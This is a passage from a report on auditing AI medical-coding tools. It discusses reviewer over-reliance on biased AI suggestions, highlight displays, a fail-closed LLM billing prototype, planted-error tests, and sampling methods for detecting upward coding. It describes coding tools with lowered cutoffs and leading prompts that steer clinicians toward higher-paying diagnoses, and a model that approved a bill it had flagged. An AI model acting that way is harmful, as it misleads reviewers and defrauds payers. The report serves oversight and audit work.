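Some of the AI models were reasonably accurate. The researchers had deliberately biased others, for example by training one to predict pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or older. Half of the clinicians also saw a heat map of the parts of the X-ray that the model had relied on. For the age-biased model, the map could highlight something irrelevant, such as low bone density, which should have alerted the clinicians to the bias.

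| What the clinicians saw | Change from unaided accuracy of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 points |
| Accurate model with heat map | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 points |

The heat maps recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased models, and the difference was not statistically significant. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a recovery of 7.2, so a useful effect is still possible, but heat maps probably don't undo most of the loss.

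Faithful text highlights may work better than the heat maps did because text is easier to read. Jabbour said the problem was that "the clinician has to understand what the explanation is communicating", and a doctor can learn very little from a bright patch over a rib. A coder who sees "ferrous sulfate" highlighted for D62 can recognize the bad shortcut at once.

Seeing many biased suggestions could make reviewers better or worse at catching them. Each clinician in the trial saw only three biased predictions, too few to notice a pattern. An auditor who reads 200 charts with D62 may notice by the thirtieth that the tool proposes the code whenever iron appears on the medication list. But a coder who approves such charts every day may come to think of them as normal, especially in a hospital that already bills that way. None of these experiments paid reviewers more for accepting the wrong answer,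 whereas a hospital's own coders work for an employer that gains when they do.

### Experience and confidence

Expertise helps people resist bad advice, but not enough to rely on. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarizes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 40 mammograms with AI suggestions, 12 of them deliberately wrong. Wrong suggestions lowered the share of correct ratings from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones.

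*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found a much smaller effect in a pathology experiment, where wrong AI advice overturned correct assessments at a rate of 7 percent. More experienced pathologists depended less on the AI. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more common, though it seemed to make their consequences worse. The pathologists made their own assessments before seeing the AI's, whereas a coder who opens a chart with a suggestion on the screen has no earlier judgment to defend.

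Reviewers' opinions of highlights are a poor substitute for testing whether highlights help. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) had 86 intensive care doctors choose doses of fluid and a blood pressure drug. Seeing an AI recommendation moved the fluid dose by an average of 90 milliliters an hour, compared with 85 when the recommendation came with a list of the factors behind it, so the explanation did not increase the AI's influence. Doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were had no relation to how closely they followed them.

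Explanations can also make clinicians more confident without making them more accurate. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026), junior doctors became more accurate when given explained advice on insulin doses and senior doctors barely changed, but both groups felt more confident. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar across 51 studies. Explanations that mark the influential parts of an image, much as highlights mark text, often improved clinicians' opinion of the tool, but their effect on decisions and over-reliance was less clear.

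Over-reliance doesn't appear in every study. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, identifies 10 that describe over-reliance or related biases. It also identifies two in which reliance did not change when researchers added explanations or fitted the tool into the workflow. Most of the 57 weren't designed to detect people accepting wrong answers, so 10 is probably a minimum.

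### Law students checking court files

The experiment most like a billing audit concerns court review of debt lawsuits. When a debt buyer sues someone who never responds, the court can grant a default judgment, but staff first have to check the file against a list of legal requirements. Much as with a hospital claim, the party that stands to gain prepares the paperwork and nobody argues the other side. At the Los Angeles Superior Court, staff attorneys have about four minutes per case, and a file averages around 55 pages. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) rechecked 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that 4 percent had defects that should have prevented the judgment and 10 percent had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount.

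They then built an assistant that checks each requirement, recommends whether the file satisfies it, and highlights the relevant quotations and tables in the original documents. In a controlled study with 66 law students, those with the assistant were 6.0 percent more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9 percent faster than those without it. The largest gains came on requirements that needed a long search through the file, where errors fell by up to 62 percent.

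This is the best evidence for highlights, which seem to have helped because finding the right page was much of the work. An auditor of the pressure ulcer chart also has to find the right page, because the stage appears only in a nurse's note that the tool never read.

Unlike a typical coding tool, the assistant can recommend failure, and this difference matters more than the highlights. It flags a requirement for a person if it finds too little evidence, and it fails the whole requirement if any part fails. A coding tool built the same way would check separately whether a clinician documented the condition, whether it affected care and whether the measurements fit, and highlight text for each answer. Most tools instead propose a code and then justify it.

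The comparison was also between the whole assistant and no assistant, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the citations. Worledge and colleagues cite a study by Nielsen and colleagues that comes closer. It had 206 law students work with legal complaints, and AI highlighting cut their time by 30 percent with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries improved neither speed nor quality. But the study tested how well students worked with a document and included no wrong recommendations, so it can't show whether highlights make such recommendations more convincing.

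### The case for and against, tested on four wrong codes

The claim that highlights save time is well supported. *HoT*, Worledge and colleagues, and Nielsen's experiment all found time savings between 24 and 30 percent, although all three tested students. It is also plausible that highlights expose invented support, since physicians rarely gave up a right answer when they thought the citations didn't back the alternative.

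The main objection to highlights is that the highlighted text can be genuine and still not justify the code. A second objection is that a highlight draws attention away from the rest of the chart. This has happened in radiology with older software that marked suspicious areas on scans. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* cites work in which incorrect prompts made readers miss cancers they had found unaided. In the court study, however, highlights led people to pages they would otherwise have missed. The effect depends largely on how much reviewers would have read without highlights. Highlights can only narrow the reading of someone who has an hour and would have read the whole chart, but they may help someone who has four minutes and would have skimmed it.

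The invented charts with wrong codes put these arguments to work on particular cases.

Highlights in the original note should help reviewers a lot in catching the invented anemia quotation, because a missing highlight is hard to overlook. But a quotation printed beside the code works like a supportive citation, and physicians in Chanda's study gave up a right answer in 15 of 23 cases with such a citation.

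In the case of the 2019 stroke, whether coders notice the problem depends on the length of the highlight. Kim and colleagues displayed the four most important words with five more on either side, up to 14 words in all. A highlight that long would cover the whole line, including the year and "full recovery", and most coders would see the problem. A shorter one might not strike them as odd, since Cheng and colleagues found that human coders also cut phrases short.

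Highlights probably make it harder to catch an unsupported hyponatremia code when nobody responded to the low sodium result. Without a highlight, the reviewer has to search the chart for a basis for the code and may notice that nobody responded. A highlight immediately shows the reviewer the word "hyponatremia" in the discharge summary. None of the experiments tested errors of this type, where the evidence against the suggestion is something missing from the chart.

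The kidney injury is the worst case for highlights because the highlighted sentence satisfies the coding rules, while the reason to doubt the diagnosis is clinical. Even a reviewer who knows the creatinine thresholds may not stop to check them. The very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study had the relevant knowledge and still got fewer than half of the misleading cases right.

A tool biased toward higher-paying codes is likely to produce many errors like the sodium and kidney codes, because its training on past claims and its low cutoffs lead it to cite real chart text that doesn't quite justify the code. Invented quotations are the easiest error for a vendor to remove, and almost all the quotations that Zhang and colleagues tested were already exact. As vendors remove the remaining invented quotations, a larger share of errors will be ones that highlights make look sound.

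### A hypothetical batch of 1,000 suggestions

Suppose a tool proposes 1,000 codes, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong. The number of errors that reviewers catch is the sum, over the kinds of error, of

wrong codes of that kind × share of that kind that reviewers catch

The catch rates below are invented, since nobody has measured them for coding. The 92 percent comes from Chanda's physicians when they thought the citation was unsupportive, and the 35 percent from when they did not. The 60 percent for old conditions assumes that the highlight includes the date a little under half the time. The rates without highlights are guesses that fall as the checking gets harder. If the four kinds are equally common, the averages are 72.5 percent without highlights and 55.5 percent with them, close to what the students in *HoT* achieved.

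| Kind of wrong code | Caught without highlights | Caught with highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation that isn't in the chart | 80% | 92% |
| Old condition coded as current | 75% | 60% |
| Condition that did not affect care | 70% | 35% |
| Diagnosis that does not meet the medical criteria | 65% | 35% |

The mix of errors then decides whether highlights help:

| Invented quotations | Old conditions | No effect on care | Criteria not met | Caught without highlights | Caught with highlights |
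|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 78 | 83 |
| 70 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 77 | 77 |
| 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 73 | 56 |
| 0 | 20 | 40 | 40 | 69 | 40 |

On these assumptions, highlights help only when about 70 percent or more of the wrong codes rest on invented quotations. When none do, reviewers with highlights let 60 wrong codes through to the claims, compared with 31 for reviewers without them.

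At the students' rates, reviewers without highlights wrongly reject 191 of the 900 correct codes, and reviewers with highlights wrongly reject 140. So even in the bottom row, the group with highlights makes more correct decisions overall, 800 against 778. A vendor could truthfully report that highlights raised reviewers' accuracy, even though the number of wrong codes on claims almost doubled.

Both changes also increase the hospital's revenue. If each code is worth $581, as D62 is when it decides the payment tier, the 29 extra wrong codes bring in $16,849 that the hospital isn't owed, and the 51 valid codes that reviewers no longer reject bring in $29,631 that it is. A hospital that judges the highlights by revenue will see a gain of $46,480 and may not check how much of it is owed.

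The time saved by highlights doesn't by itself make up for the missed errors. At 15 seconds per suggestion, highlights save about 4.2 hours over the batch, enough to read 36 charts in full at seven minutes each. About 7 percent of the accepted codes in the bottom row are wrong, so rereading 36 accepted codes at random would catch two or three errors, compared with the 29 missed.

The weakest assumption is the catch rate without highlights, because the students had so little to read. If a rushed coder with a long chart and no highlights catches only 35 of the 100 errors, highlights improve the catch rate in every row of the table. If the coder catches 60, highlights lower the catch rate whenever the four kinds of error are equally common.

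## Organising the review and the records it needs

Highlights can make a wrong code look sound, so a hospital has reason to change what reviewers see and in what order, without waiting for a better tool. Experiments support some of the steps below, and the rest are based on common sense.

### Reading before the suggestion appears

For a random share of charts, the reviewer codes from the record alone, saves the result, and only then sees what the tool proposed. The software logs any change the reviewer makes afterward. Suppose a reviewer does this on 100 charts and changes 20 codes after seeing the suggestions, and 18 of those changes raise the payment. The tool may have caught real omissions, but a second reviewer should read the charts with those 18 changes.

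At seven or eight minutes a chart, 100 charts take about 12 hours. The evidence for having reviewers judge before they see the AI's answer is indirect. In the pathology experiment, people who judged first rarely gave up a correct assessment, but the experiment had no comparison group that saw the AI's answer before judging. Researchers take the same precaution when they need reliable human judgments. For *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?* (2026), three reviewers checked 400 pairs of cases that differed in one piece of evidence. They could not see the models' judgments or each other's answers, and they learned what the change was meant to do only after judging its effect.

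On the remaining charts, the reviewer sees the evidence before the proposed code. For a possible D62, the screen first shows the relevant passages and results from all documents in date order. The reviewer writes down the code the evidence supports and then sees the proposal. The Google DeepMind fact-checking experiment supports this step, since quoted evidence without a verdict was the safest display there. The vendor has to build this screen, and an experienced coder can still guess the proposed code from three passages about blood loss. Adding passages about the patient's other conditions weakens the hint but gives the coder more to read.

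### Requirements, objections and money

The reviewer then goes through a list of the code's requirements and marks each as found, contradicted or missing. For example, an obstetrician might write "acute blood loss anemia" for a woman who was already anemic before she gave birth, and nobody might order iron or another blood test.

| What D62 requires | What the chart contains | Mark |
|---|---|---|
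| A provider's diagnosis | "Acute blood loss anemia" in the progress note | Found |
| A fall in hemoglobin caused by acute blood loss | 9.6 before the birth and 9.4 after it, with 200 milliliters of blood lost | Contradicted |
| Some effect on care during the stay | No treatment, extra test or delay in the orders, progress notes or nursing notes | Missing |

A highlight would cover only the first row. The last row lists the documents the reviewer searched, so a colleague can check that nothing is there.

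Someone has to write a list for each code and revise it every October, when the coding guidelines change. A hospital could start with the 20 codes that most often determine the payment tier on their own. The Los Angeles court assistant used such a list, but nobody has tested one with medical coders. The best direct evidence comes from language models, in the German prototype described below.

The list should also name where evidence against each code would appear. For D62, this includes earlier hemoglobin results, the recorded blood loss, and words such as "chronic" or "without". For acute kidney injury, it includes urine output and any creatinine result from before admission. *LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites* (2026) describes a comparable rule for an audit outside billing. Before the auditors publish a claim about a page or an insurer, a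 person checks the quotation, its context, the legal or medical source and the counterargument.

Looking up a few named values probably takes a minute or two, or longer if the laboratory results are in another system. No one has measured how many wrong codes this would expose. The closest evidence is discouraging, since giving the fact-checkers arguments for both sides didn't help them, perhaps because they skipped the arguments. A lookup is harder to skip if the reviewer has to type in a value, such as last month's creatinine.

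The reviewer shouldn't see what the code is worth until the decision is saved, so someone has to turn off the grouper's display during review. The April 2026 draft of ACDIS/AHIMA's *Guidelines for Achieving a Compliant Query Practice*, the professional standard for questions to clinicians, bars any mention of payment in a query. The same reasoning applies to coders, but no experiment has tested it on them.

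Hiding the payment from reviewers takes almost no effort but works only partly, because any experienced coder knows that D62 is a complication code. The choice of charts can also reveal which codes raise payment. Whoever selects the charts should consider payment, since errors matter most there, but should also include stays where the code does not affect payment and stays where a code may be missing.

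### A prototype that withholds approval

Some of these checks need no language model. A simple program can check whether a code existed on the day of discharge or whether two codes exclude each other. *A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification*, published in September 2026 by Jan Hölter and three colleagues at Aschaffenburg University of Applied Sciences in Germany, separates such checks from the reading of notes.

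The prototype checks bills against an invented catalog of 14 services, such as consultations, injections and wound care, with a structure borrowed from the German fee schedule for doctors. It handles a case as follows:

1. Ordinary code finds the edition of the catalog that applied on the treatment date. If there isn't exactly one, the case stops there.
2. The same code checks that each billed service is in the catalog, that the total quantity is within the limit, and that no two services exclude each other.
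3. A language model receives the note, one billed service and the documentation that service requires. It doesn't see the rest of the catalog.
4. The model returns one of three verdicts: the note supports the service, the note contradicts it, or required information is missing.
5. For the first two verdicts, the model must also quote the note. The program searches the note for the quotation and throws the verdict out if no quotation matches exactly.
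6. A fixed rule combines the results. Any contradiction or broken rule means "not supported". Otherwise, a missing rule or an unusable verdict means "not evaluable", and missing information means "insufficient documentation". The program approves the bill only if every service has passed every check.

Hölter and colleagues call this last property fail-closed, meaning that the program withholds approval when something goes wrong. They tested it on 36 short cases they drafted with an AI model and then edited. Nine cases deserved approval and 27 did not. Four language models running on the researchers' own machines judged every case under the contract, and again in a single step with the whole catalog in the prompt.

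| Model | Right in one step | Right under the contract | Wrongly approved in one step | Wrongly approved under the contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma4:31b | 35 | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| medgemma:27b | 19 | 22 | 14 | 5 |
| qwen3:14b | 32 | 33 | 2 | 0 |
| qwen3:4b | 32 | 28 | 0 | 1 |
| All four | 118 of 144 | 111 of 144 | 16 | 6 |

Overall, the models got slightly fewer cases right under the contract but wrongly approved far fewer. Nearly all of the reduction in wrongful approvals came from medgemma, which had approved more than half of the bills it should have stopped. The strongest model in the one-step test, gemma4, wrongly approved nothing with or without the contract, but got seven fewer cases right with it. A hospital with a good model might therefore gain little in accuracy, although it would get a record of why each bill passed or failed.

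A third run kept the structure but removed the lists of required documentation. Medgemma then made 10 wrong approvals, and the four models together made 16, the same as in the one-step run. So the lists seem to have prevented more wrong approvals than the structure did. They also helped all four models identify missing information. Of the 14 services with something missing, gemma4 recognized 13 with the lists and 7 without, medgemma 5 and 0, qwen3:14b 14 and 11, and qwen3:4b 12 and 11.

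One bill included the code I1, which isn't in the catalog; the code for drawing blood is I01. When qwen3:14b reviewed the bill in one step, it identified that no rule existed for I1 but still approved the bill. The contract's fixed rules would have prevented that approval.

Over the two runs with the contract's structure, the quotation rule threw out 21 verdicts, 19 of which were right. In one case, the note stated that the doctor had not examined the patient. Gemma4 correctly found a contradiction but supplied no quotation, so the case ended as "not evaluable". When a hospital is checking its own bills, a person then has to review the case. An insurer using the same design could deny payment whenever the program withheld approval, and a doctor would then lose money because the program failed to supply a quotation. Withholding approval also guards against only one kind of mistake, because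 the program never looks for services that the doctor forgot to bill.

An exact quotation doesn't prove that a code is correct. The program checks only that the quoted words appear somewhere in the note, not whether they are relevant, and even a single matching letter passes. The contract approves a bill only if every service on it has a matching quotation, so all six wrongly approved bills had one for each service.

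In the invented kidney injury chart, the doctor's sentence would pass every step, because the prototype checks whether the note supports the bill but not whether the creatinine results support the note. Its cases were a few sentences long, each model ran once, and Hölter and colleagues did not test it with human reviewers.

The division of labor between fixed rules and the model is the idea that transfers best to hospital coding. Fixed rules can check the edition of the code set, the exclusion list for complications, the type and date of the note, and numerical thresholds such as a creatinine rise of 0.3. The model reads only what the rules can't check, and it may answer that something is missing.

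### Testing the reviewers

A hospital can measure how well its reviewers catch wrong codes by planting some. Software researchers test programs that check computer code in the same way. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) tested AI auditors on 12 correct items and a defective copy of each. All the defective copies had passed the formal proof checker, much as a wrong billing code can satisfy every written rule. The auditors caught 10 of the 12 defects at first and all 12 after retries, and they accepted every correct item. The test needs correct items because an auditor that rejects everything would also catch every defect. An expert who checked the material needed about five minutes per pair.

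Hospital charts would take longer. At half an hour a pair, 20 pairs take 10 hours, and the hospital can reuse them until reviewers begin to recognize them. Two senior coders should first agree on the correct codes. The planted errors should include errors based on genuine chart text, such as an old stroke coded as current or a low sodium nobody treated, and codes that pay too little. They should also be rare, because frequent errors would make reviewers more alert than usual. The hospital has to use copies of old charts that can't reach the billing system, because a planted code on a real claim would make that claim false.

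Here are invented results for three reviewers, each of whom met 20 planted errors and 20 correct codes scattered through ordinary work. The last column assumes that the tool is right 90 percent of the time and comes from this formula:

acceptance rate = share right × (1 − share of right codes rejected) + share wrong × (1 − share of wrong codes caught)

| Reviewer | Median time per suggestion | Planted errors caught | Correct codes rejected | Acceptance rate |
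|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 seconds | 4 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 98% |
| B | 70 seconds | 14 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 89% |
| C | 95 seconds | 17 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 78% |

A perfect reviewer would accept 90 percent. Reviewer B accepted 89 percent but let six planted errors through, which a manager who sees only acceptance rates would miss. A rate well above the tool's known accuracy, like A's, does mean that the reviewer is missing errors.

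Time per case can also mislead, because a coder may be fast when the chart is short. Auditors can compare the time spent with the length of the text and check a log of which documents the coder opened. Someone who accepts a code in 20 seconds on a 1,500-word discharge summary did not read it. Auditors can also compare the time spent on suggestions that raise the payment with the time spent on those that lower it, since reviewers whose employer watches revenue may look harder at suggestions that lower it.

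Twenty errors are too few to rank reviewers precisely. B's true catch rate could be from about 48 to 85 percent, so B and C may be equally good, while A is almost certainly worse than both. The pooled results are more informative. If every reviewer misses the untreated sodium, the screen is probably at fault, and retraining one person won't fix it.

### The records to ask for

Much of what an auditor needs never appears in the chart or on the claim.

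| Record | What it reveals |
|---|---|
| Versions of the model, prompts and rules, with the dates each was live | Whether a jump in a code follows an update, and which version coded a given chart |
| Every suggestion, including rejected ones, with its score, quoted text and the reviewer's response | How often the tool proposes removals, what reviewers turn down, and whether rejected codes come back |
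| Cutoffs and revenue settings, with each change and who made it | Whether codes that pay more need less evidence |
| Queries and prompts as the clinician saw them, with the answer options, reply and response time | Whether the wording led the clinician to the diagnosis |
| Every version of the note, with authors and times | What the clinician wrote before the prompt, and what a scribe or a later edit added |
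| The vendor contract | Who gains from a higher code, who refunds it, and whether the auditor can get the other records |

Rejected suggestions are easy to lose because the rejections don't appear on claims. Suppose a tool asks obstetricians about D62 on 300 deliveries, and they decline on 120. Documentation specialists then send a second query on 60 of the 120, and the doctors change their answer on 45. The claims contain 225 D62 codes, each with a doctor's signature. Only the log would show that a fifth of them followed an earlier "no". Under the ACDIS/AHIMA draft, a manual query sent only to override the earlier answer, without new clinical findings, breaks the standard.

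The records are most useful together. This invented history belongs to the woman whose hemoglobin fell from 12.1 to 9.4:

| Time | Source | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks before | Settings | Cutoff for D62 lowered from 0.50 to 0.30; other codes unchanged |
| 08:10:00 | Note history | "Hemoglobin 9.4, start iron, recheck tomorrow." |
| 08:10:20 | Suggestion log | D62 scores 0.34 |
| 08:10:25 | Query log | Prompt titled "Acute blood loss anemia?" with one button, "Agree" |
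| 08:10:31 | Note history | "Acute blood loss anemia" added |
| 14:32:00 | Review log | Coder accepts D62 after nine seconds |

An auditor with only the chart would find a doctor's diagnosis, a treatment and a plausible blood result, and would pass the code. The code may well be right. But the prompt broke several rules in the ACDIS/AHIMA draft, which forbids titles that name an undocumented diagnosis and yes/no questions that introduce a new diagnosis. The draft also requires prompts to include the clinical findings and a way to give a different answer. Under the old cutoff, a score of 0.34 would not have produced a suggestion. The same process ran on every delivery that scored between 0.30 and 0.50, and the auditor should pull those charts, starting with the smallest falls in hemoglobin.

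Auditors should also get the targets that staff work to, because a query quota can produce weak queries even when the software's settings are neutral. ACP Hospitalist's *Do documentation improvement queries help* (2022) criticized programs that expected their specialists to query a fixed share of cases, such as 35 percent. It reported that AI tools were making this worse by flagging many "potential conditions" on every inpatient record, often without enough clinical support.

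The contract determines who can see the coding tool's logs and how long they are kept. *A framework to follow before automating medical coding*, written for the Journal of AHIMA by Kacie Geretz of the coding vendor Nym Health, advises stating both the accuracy target and its calculation in the contract, since a vendor's 95 percent accuracy figure may leave out difficult cases or weight some codes more heavily. Geretz also recommends deciding how to audit the automated claims, how often and by whom before the tool goes live. The contract should require the vendor to keep the logs for at least as long as payers can audit the claims. In 2026, CMS issued instructions for auditing 2024 Medicare Advantage payments, which depend on diagnoses from 2023, so a vendor that deletes its logs after a year would have none left for that audit.

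### What current guidance asks for

The most relevant federal guidance is the compliance guidance for Medicare Advantage that the health department's Inspector General published in February 2026. The law firm Frier Levitt quotes the guidance's list of potentially abusive practices, which includes AI-generated prompts that push doctors to add diagnoses patients did not have or that did not affect their care, and failure to remove codes that a chart review found to be unsupported. RISE Health's *3 takeaways for Medicare Advantage organizations from OIG’s new compliance guide* reports that the Inspector General also recommends audits before and after plans submit diagnoses, comparisons of diagnosis rates, and active oversight of coding vendors. The guidance is voluntary, but Frier Levitt warns that a provider who continues a listed practice will find it harder to claim ignorance in a False Claims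 Act case. The firm also advises recording how staff review, accept, reject and audit AI suggestions.

CMS has not yet settled how software should present AI coding recommendations to human reviewers. It included the question in a request for information on possible new anti-fraud rules in the Federal Register (2026), with comments invited until March 30. AHIMA (2026) replied that a tool should show how it reached the code, where the supporting documentation is, and a confidence score to help reviewers decide what to check. It also wants tools to record whether a person or the AI made each decision, and it opposes letting AI determine codes on its own.

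Most of that would help an auditor, but the confidence score could do harm, because reviewers who start with the low scores will reach a biased tool's habitual errors last. AHIMA's list also asks for the location of text that supports the code but not of text that counts against it. If CMS adopted the list unchanged, every coder would get the display that the experiments give most reason to worry about.

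ACDIS and AHIMA go further on queries. Their draft treats any message that offers a clinician a specific diagnosis for a specific patient as a query, even if the vendor calls it a nudge or an alert, and holds it to the same rules as a question from a person. The sender has to cite the source of each clinical finding and can't interpret it, so a hemoglobin of 10 must appear as a number, without the word "anemia". Staff may not search old records for diagnoses to bring into the current stay unless something in the current record prompted the search. Hospitals should check a vendor's tool themselves and keep the queries it sends.

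Hendren's *Note from the ACDIS Director* (2026) announced the final edition of the guidelines, which replaces all earlier editions and followed comments from nearly 200 individuals and groups. An auditor should cite that edition, since details may have changed. Medicare's contractors also pay attention to these guidelines. Livanta, which reviews higher-weighted diagnosis related group claims, explained the changes in the 2022 edition to hospitals in its newsletter *Higher-Weighted Diagnosis Related Groups (HWDRG) Validation* (2023).

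Frank Cohen, a statistician who testifies in billing cases, argues in ICD10monitor's *The Algorithm Coded Claim* that whoever monitors a coding algorithm must be separate from whoever runs it. He expects regulators to look for that independence, though the Inspector General has not made it a formal minimum requirement. The planted-error tests should be independent too, because a billing department that sets its own test can make it easy.

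The ACDIS/AHIMA draft is not legally binding, and it limits how others may use it. A small lapse, such as one missing date on a clinical finding, doesn't make a query noncompliant if the rest meets the core requirements. An insurer misuses the draft if it denies a claim solely because a query broke one of the draft's rules. The auditor still has to show that the chart doesn't support the code.

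## Sampling charts and measuring which way errors lean

To find out whether a coding tool leans upward, an auditor has to count errors in both directions, including codes that should be on the bill but are missing. Counting the missing codes requires recoding a random sample of all the hospital's encounters from scratch. Comparisons with peers and with the months before go-live can show that a rate has moved, and the tool's logs can show what it proposed, but neither is enough to count the missing codes.

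### Why accepted suggestions and flagged claims fall short

Suppose two hospitals each have 10,000 deliveries a year, and each bills the wrong payment tier on 1,500 of them. Hospital A bills 1,200 too high and 300 too low, while Hospital B bills 750 in each direction. An auditor who checks only accepted suggestions for D62 can find codes that shouldn't be on the bill, but not codes that are missing because nobody proposed them. Every error the auditor finds at either hospital will have raised the payment, so Hospital B's tool will look as biased as Hospital A's.

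Checking only flagged claims causes a similar problem. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Compliance Audit of Specific Diagnosis Codes* (March 2026) covered Priority Health, a Michigan insurer. The auditors picked out 2,515 cases, each covering one member for one payment year, that fit a suspicious pattern, such as a cancer diagnosis on a single claim with no cancer treatment in the six months before or after. They sampled 300 of these cases, and the charts did not support the diagnosis in 252, or 84 percent.

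Priority objected that the method was skewed toward overpayments, because the auditors had asked for records only on diagnoses the plan had submitted and so could not have found ones it had missed. The Inspector General replied that the audit was meant to cover only the selected codes, and that the auditors had credited the plan where a chart supported a milder form of the same disease. The result is good evidence about the $5.9 million that CMS paid for those flagged diagnoses, but very weak evidence about the plan's coding in general, since CMS paid Priority about $2.1 billion over the same two years.

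To measure bias, the auditor starts with a sampling frame, a list of every encounter in the period. It should include charts the tool skipped, charts where it proposed nothing, and charts whose claims the insurer refused to pay. Insurers refuse some claims because a code was too high, so leaving those out would hide some of the tool's upward errors. CMS's *Updates of Chapters 4 and 8 in Publication (Pub.) 100-08* (2023), part of the manual for Medicare's audit contractors, excludes unpaid claims, which makes sense for calculating a repayment. The auditor then draws the charts with a random number generator and records its starting value so that anyone can reproduce the sample.

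The coders who review the sample should not see the billed codes or the tool's suggestions. Existing codes are a poor standard because many are missing. In *Clinical Outcome Prediction from Admission Notes using Self-Supervised Knowledge Integration* (2021), 60 percent of the intensive care records analyzed lacked a code for at least one diagnosis or procedure indicated in the notes.

Two coders should read every chart independently, and a third should settle disagreements. The Inspector General's contractor and CMS's reviewers gave a second reading mainly to charts that failed the first, which tends to understate bias.

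### Two hundred charts

Auditors sample 200 of Hospital A's deliveries and recode them. The new codes change the payment tier for 30 deliveries, of which the hospital had billed 24 too high and 6 too low. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example values every error at D62's $581.

The error rate is 30 ÷ 200, or 15 percent. Another random sample would give a slightly different figure, and the usual 95 percent confidence interval shows how different:

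15% ± 1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 200) = 15% ± 4.9 points

So the rate across all 10,000 deliveries is probably between 10 and 20 percent.

To test whether the errors lean upward, the auditors calculate how often at least 24 of 30 errors would be upward if each were equally likely to go up or down. This is the same as the chance of getting at least 24 heads in 30 coin tosses. Of the 1,073,741,824 possible sequences of tosses, 768,212 have 24 or more heads, so the chance is about 7 in 10,000, and luck is a poor explanation for the split. The best estimate is that 80 percent of the hospital's tier errors are upward, with an interval of roughly 63 to 90 percent.

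The net payment error in the sample is (24 − 6) × $581, or $10,458. That is $52.29 per chart, or $522,900 over 10,000 deliveries.

The same audit at Hospital B might come out like this:

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Charts in the wrong tier | 30 of 200 | 30 of 200 |
| Billed too high | 24 | 15 |
| Billed too low | 6 | 15 |
| Chance of at least that many upward errors if both directions were equally likely | 0.07% | 57% |
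| Net overpayment in the sample | $10,458 | $0 |
| Estimate for 10,000 deliveries | $522,900 | $0 |

Both vendors could advertise 85 percent accuracy.

Hospital B's net error of zero is an estimate, and at 90 percent confidence the true figure could be as much as about $262,000 in either direction. An audit of this size can detect a strong lean but can't establish that there is none. With 30 errors, at least 20 must be upward for the lean to be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. If 60 percent of a tool's errors were upward, the hospital would collect $174,300 a year too much, but only about three in ten such audits would find 20 or more upward errors.

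Auditors' own mistakes affect the net overpayment less when they go in both directions, because they offset each other. If five of Hospital A's errors in each direction were really auditor mistakes, the true split would be 19 to 1 and the error rate 10 percent, but the net overpayment would still be 18 × $581.

The result also reflects the combined work of the tool and the coders, who may have leaned upward before the hospital bought any software. The auditors should therefore draw a second sample from the year before the tool went live. If the earlier split was 14 to 16, the tool, or another change made at the same time, probably caused the lean.

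### Reading more of the charts where money is at stake

A simple random sample consists mostly of stays where little can go wrong. Suppose one complication code determines the tier on 2,400 of Hospital A's deliveries, and the other 7,600 have either no complication code or several. In this example, all the upward errors are in the smaller group and all the downward errors are in the larger one. A simple random sample of 200 charts would include about 48 from the smaller group.

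Auditors can instead split the frame into groups, called strata, and sample each separately. If they read 100 charts from each group, they might find 50 errors among the single-code stays and 4 among the others. They then scale each result to the size of its group:

- Billed too high: 50% of 2,400, or 1,200 deliveries
- Billed too low: 4% of 7,600, or 304 deliveries
- Net: 896 × $581, or $520,576

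The estimate is nearly the same as before, but its margin of error is about a quarter smaller for the same amount of reading. The auditors can't put the 50 and the 4 directly into the coin-toss test, because they chose to read far more charts from the group where only upward errors occur. The weighted figures, 1,200 and 304, again put the share of upward errors at about 80 percent.

They also can't drop the larger group to save time, because CMS requires every unit in the frame to have some chance of selection. Without the 7,600, the audit would find no missed codes.

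### When one rule produces many errors

Suppose that 18 of Hospital A's 24 upward errors occurred because the tool coded anemia from an earlier pregnancy as current. This shared cause doesn't change the payment estimate. The auditors chose the charts at random, so finding 18 of these errors in 200 charts is fair evidence of about 900 deliveries with the same error. The CMS manual also explains that similar claims don't make a random selection invalid.

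The evidence of a general lean does change, because the coin-toss test treats the 30 errors as separate tosses, and a faulty rule that always errs the same way is closer to a single toss. Counting that rule's errors as one leaves 7 upward errors and 6 downward ones, which is no evidence of a lean in the rest of the tool.

Auditors should therefore record the cause of each error and report the split both ways. If one rule is to blame, the hospital can fix it and search all 10,000 charts for its effects, which is better than estimating them. If the 24 errors have 24 different causes, the cutoffs or the training data are more likely to be at fault. Auditors should also ask how long any faulty rule had been running. If a hospital takes a week to fix rules that lose it money and a year to fix the others, its errors will lean upward even if its programmers make mistakes in both directions.

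Clustering does affect the arithmetic when auditors select charts in batches, such as all the deliveries on certain days. Charts from the same day often share a coder or a software version, so each extra one adds less information:

effective sample = charts read ÷ (1 + (charts per batch − 1) × correlation within a batch)

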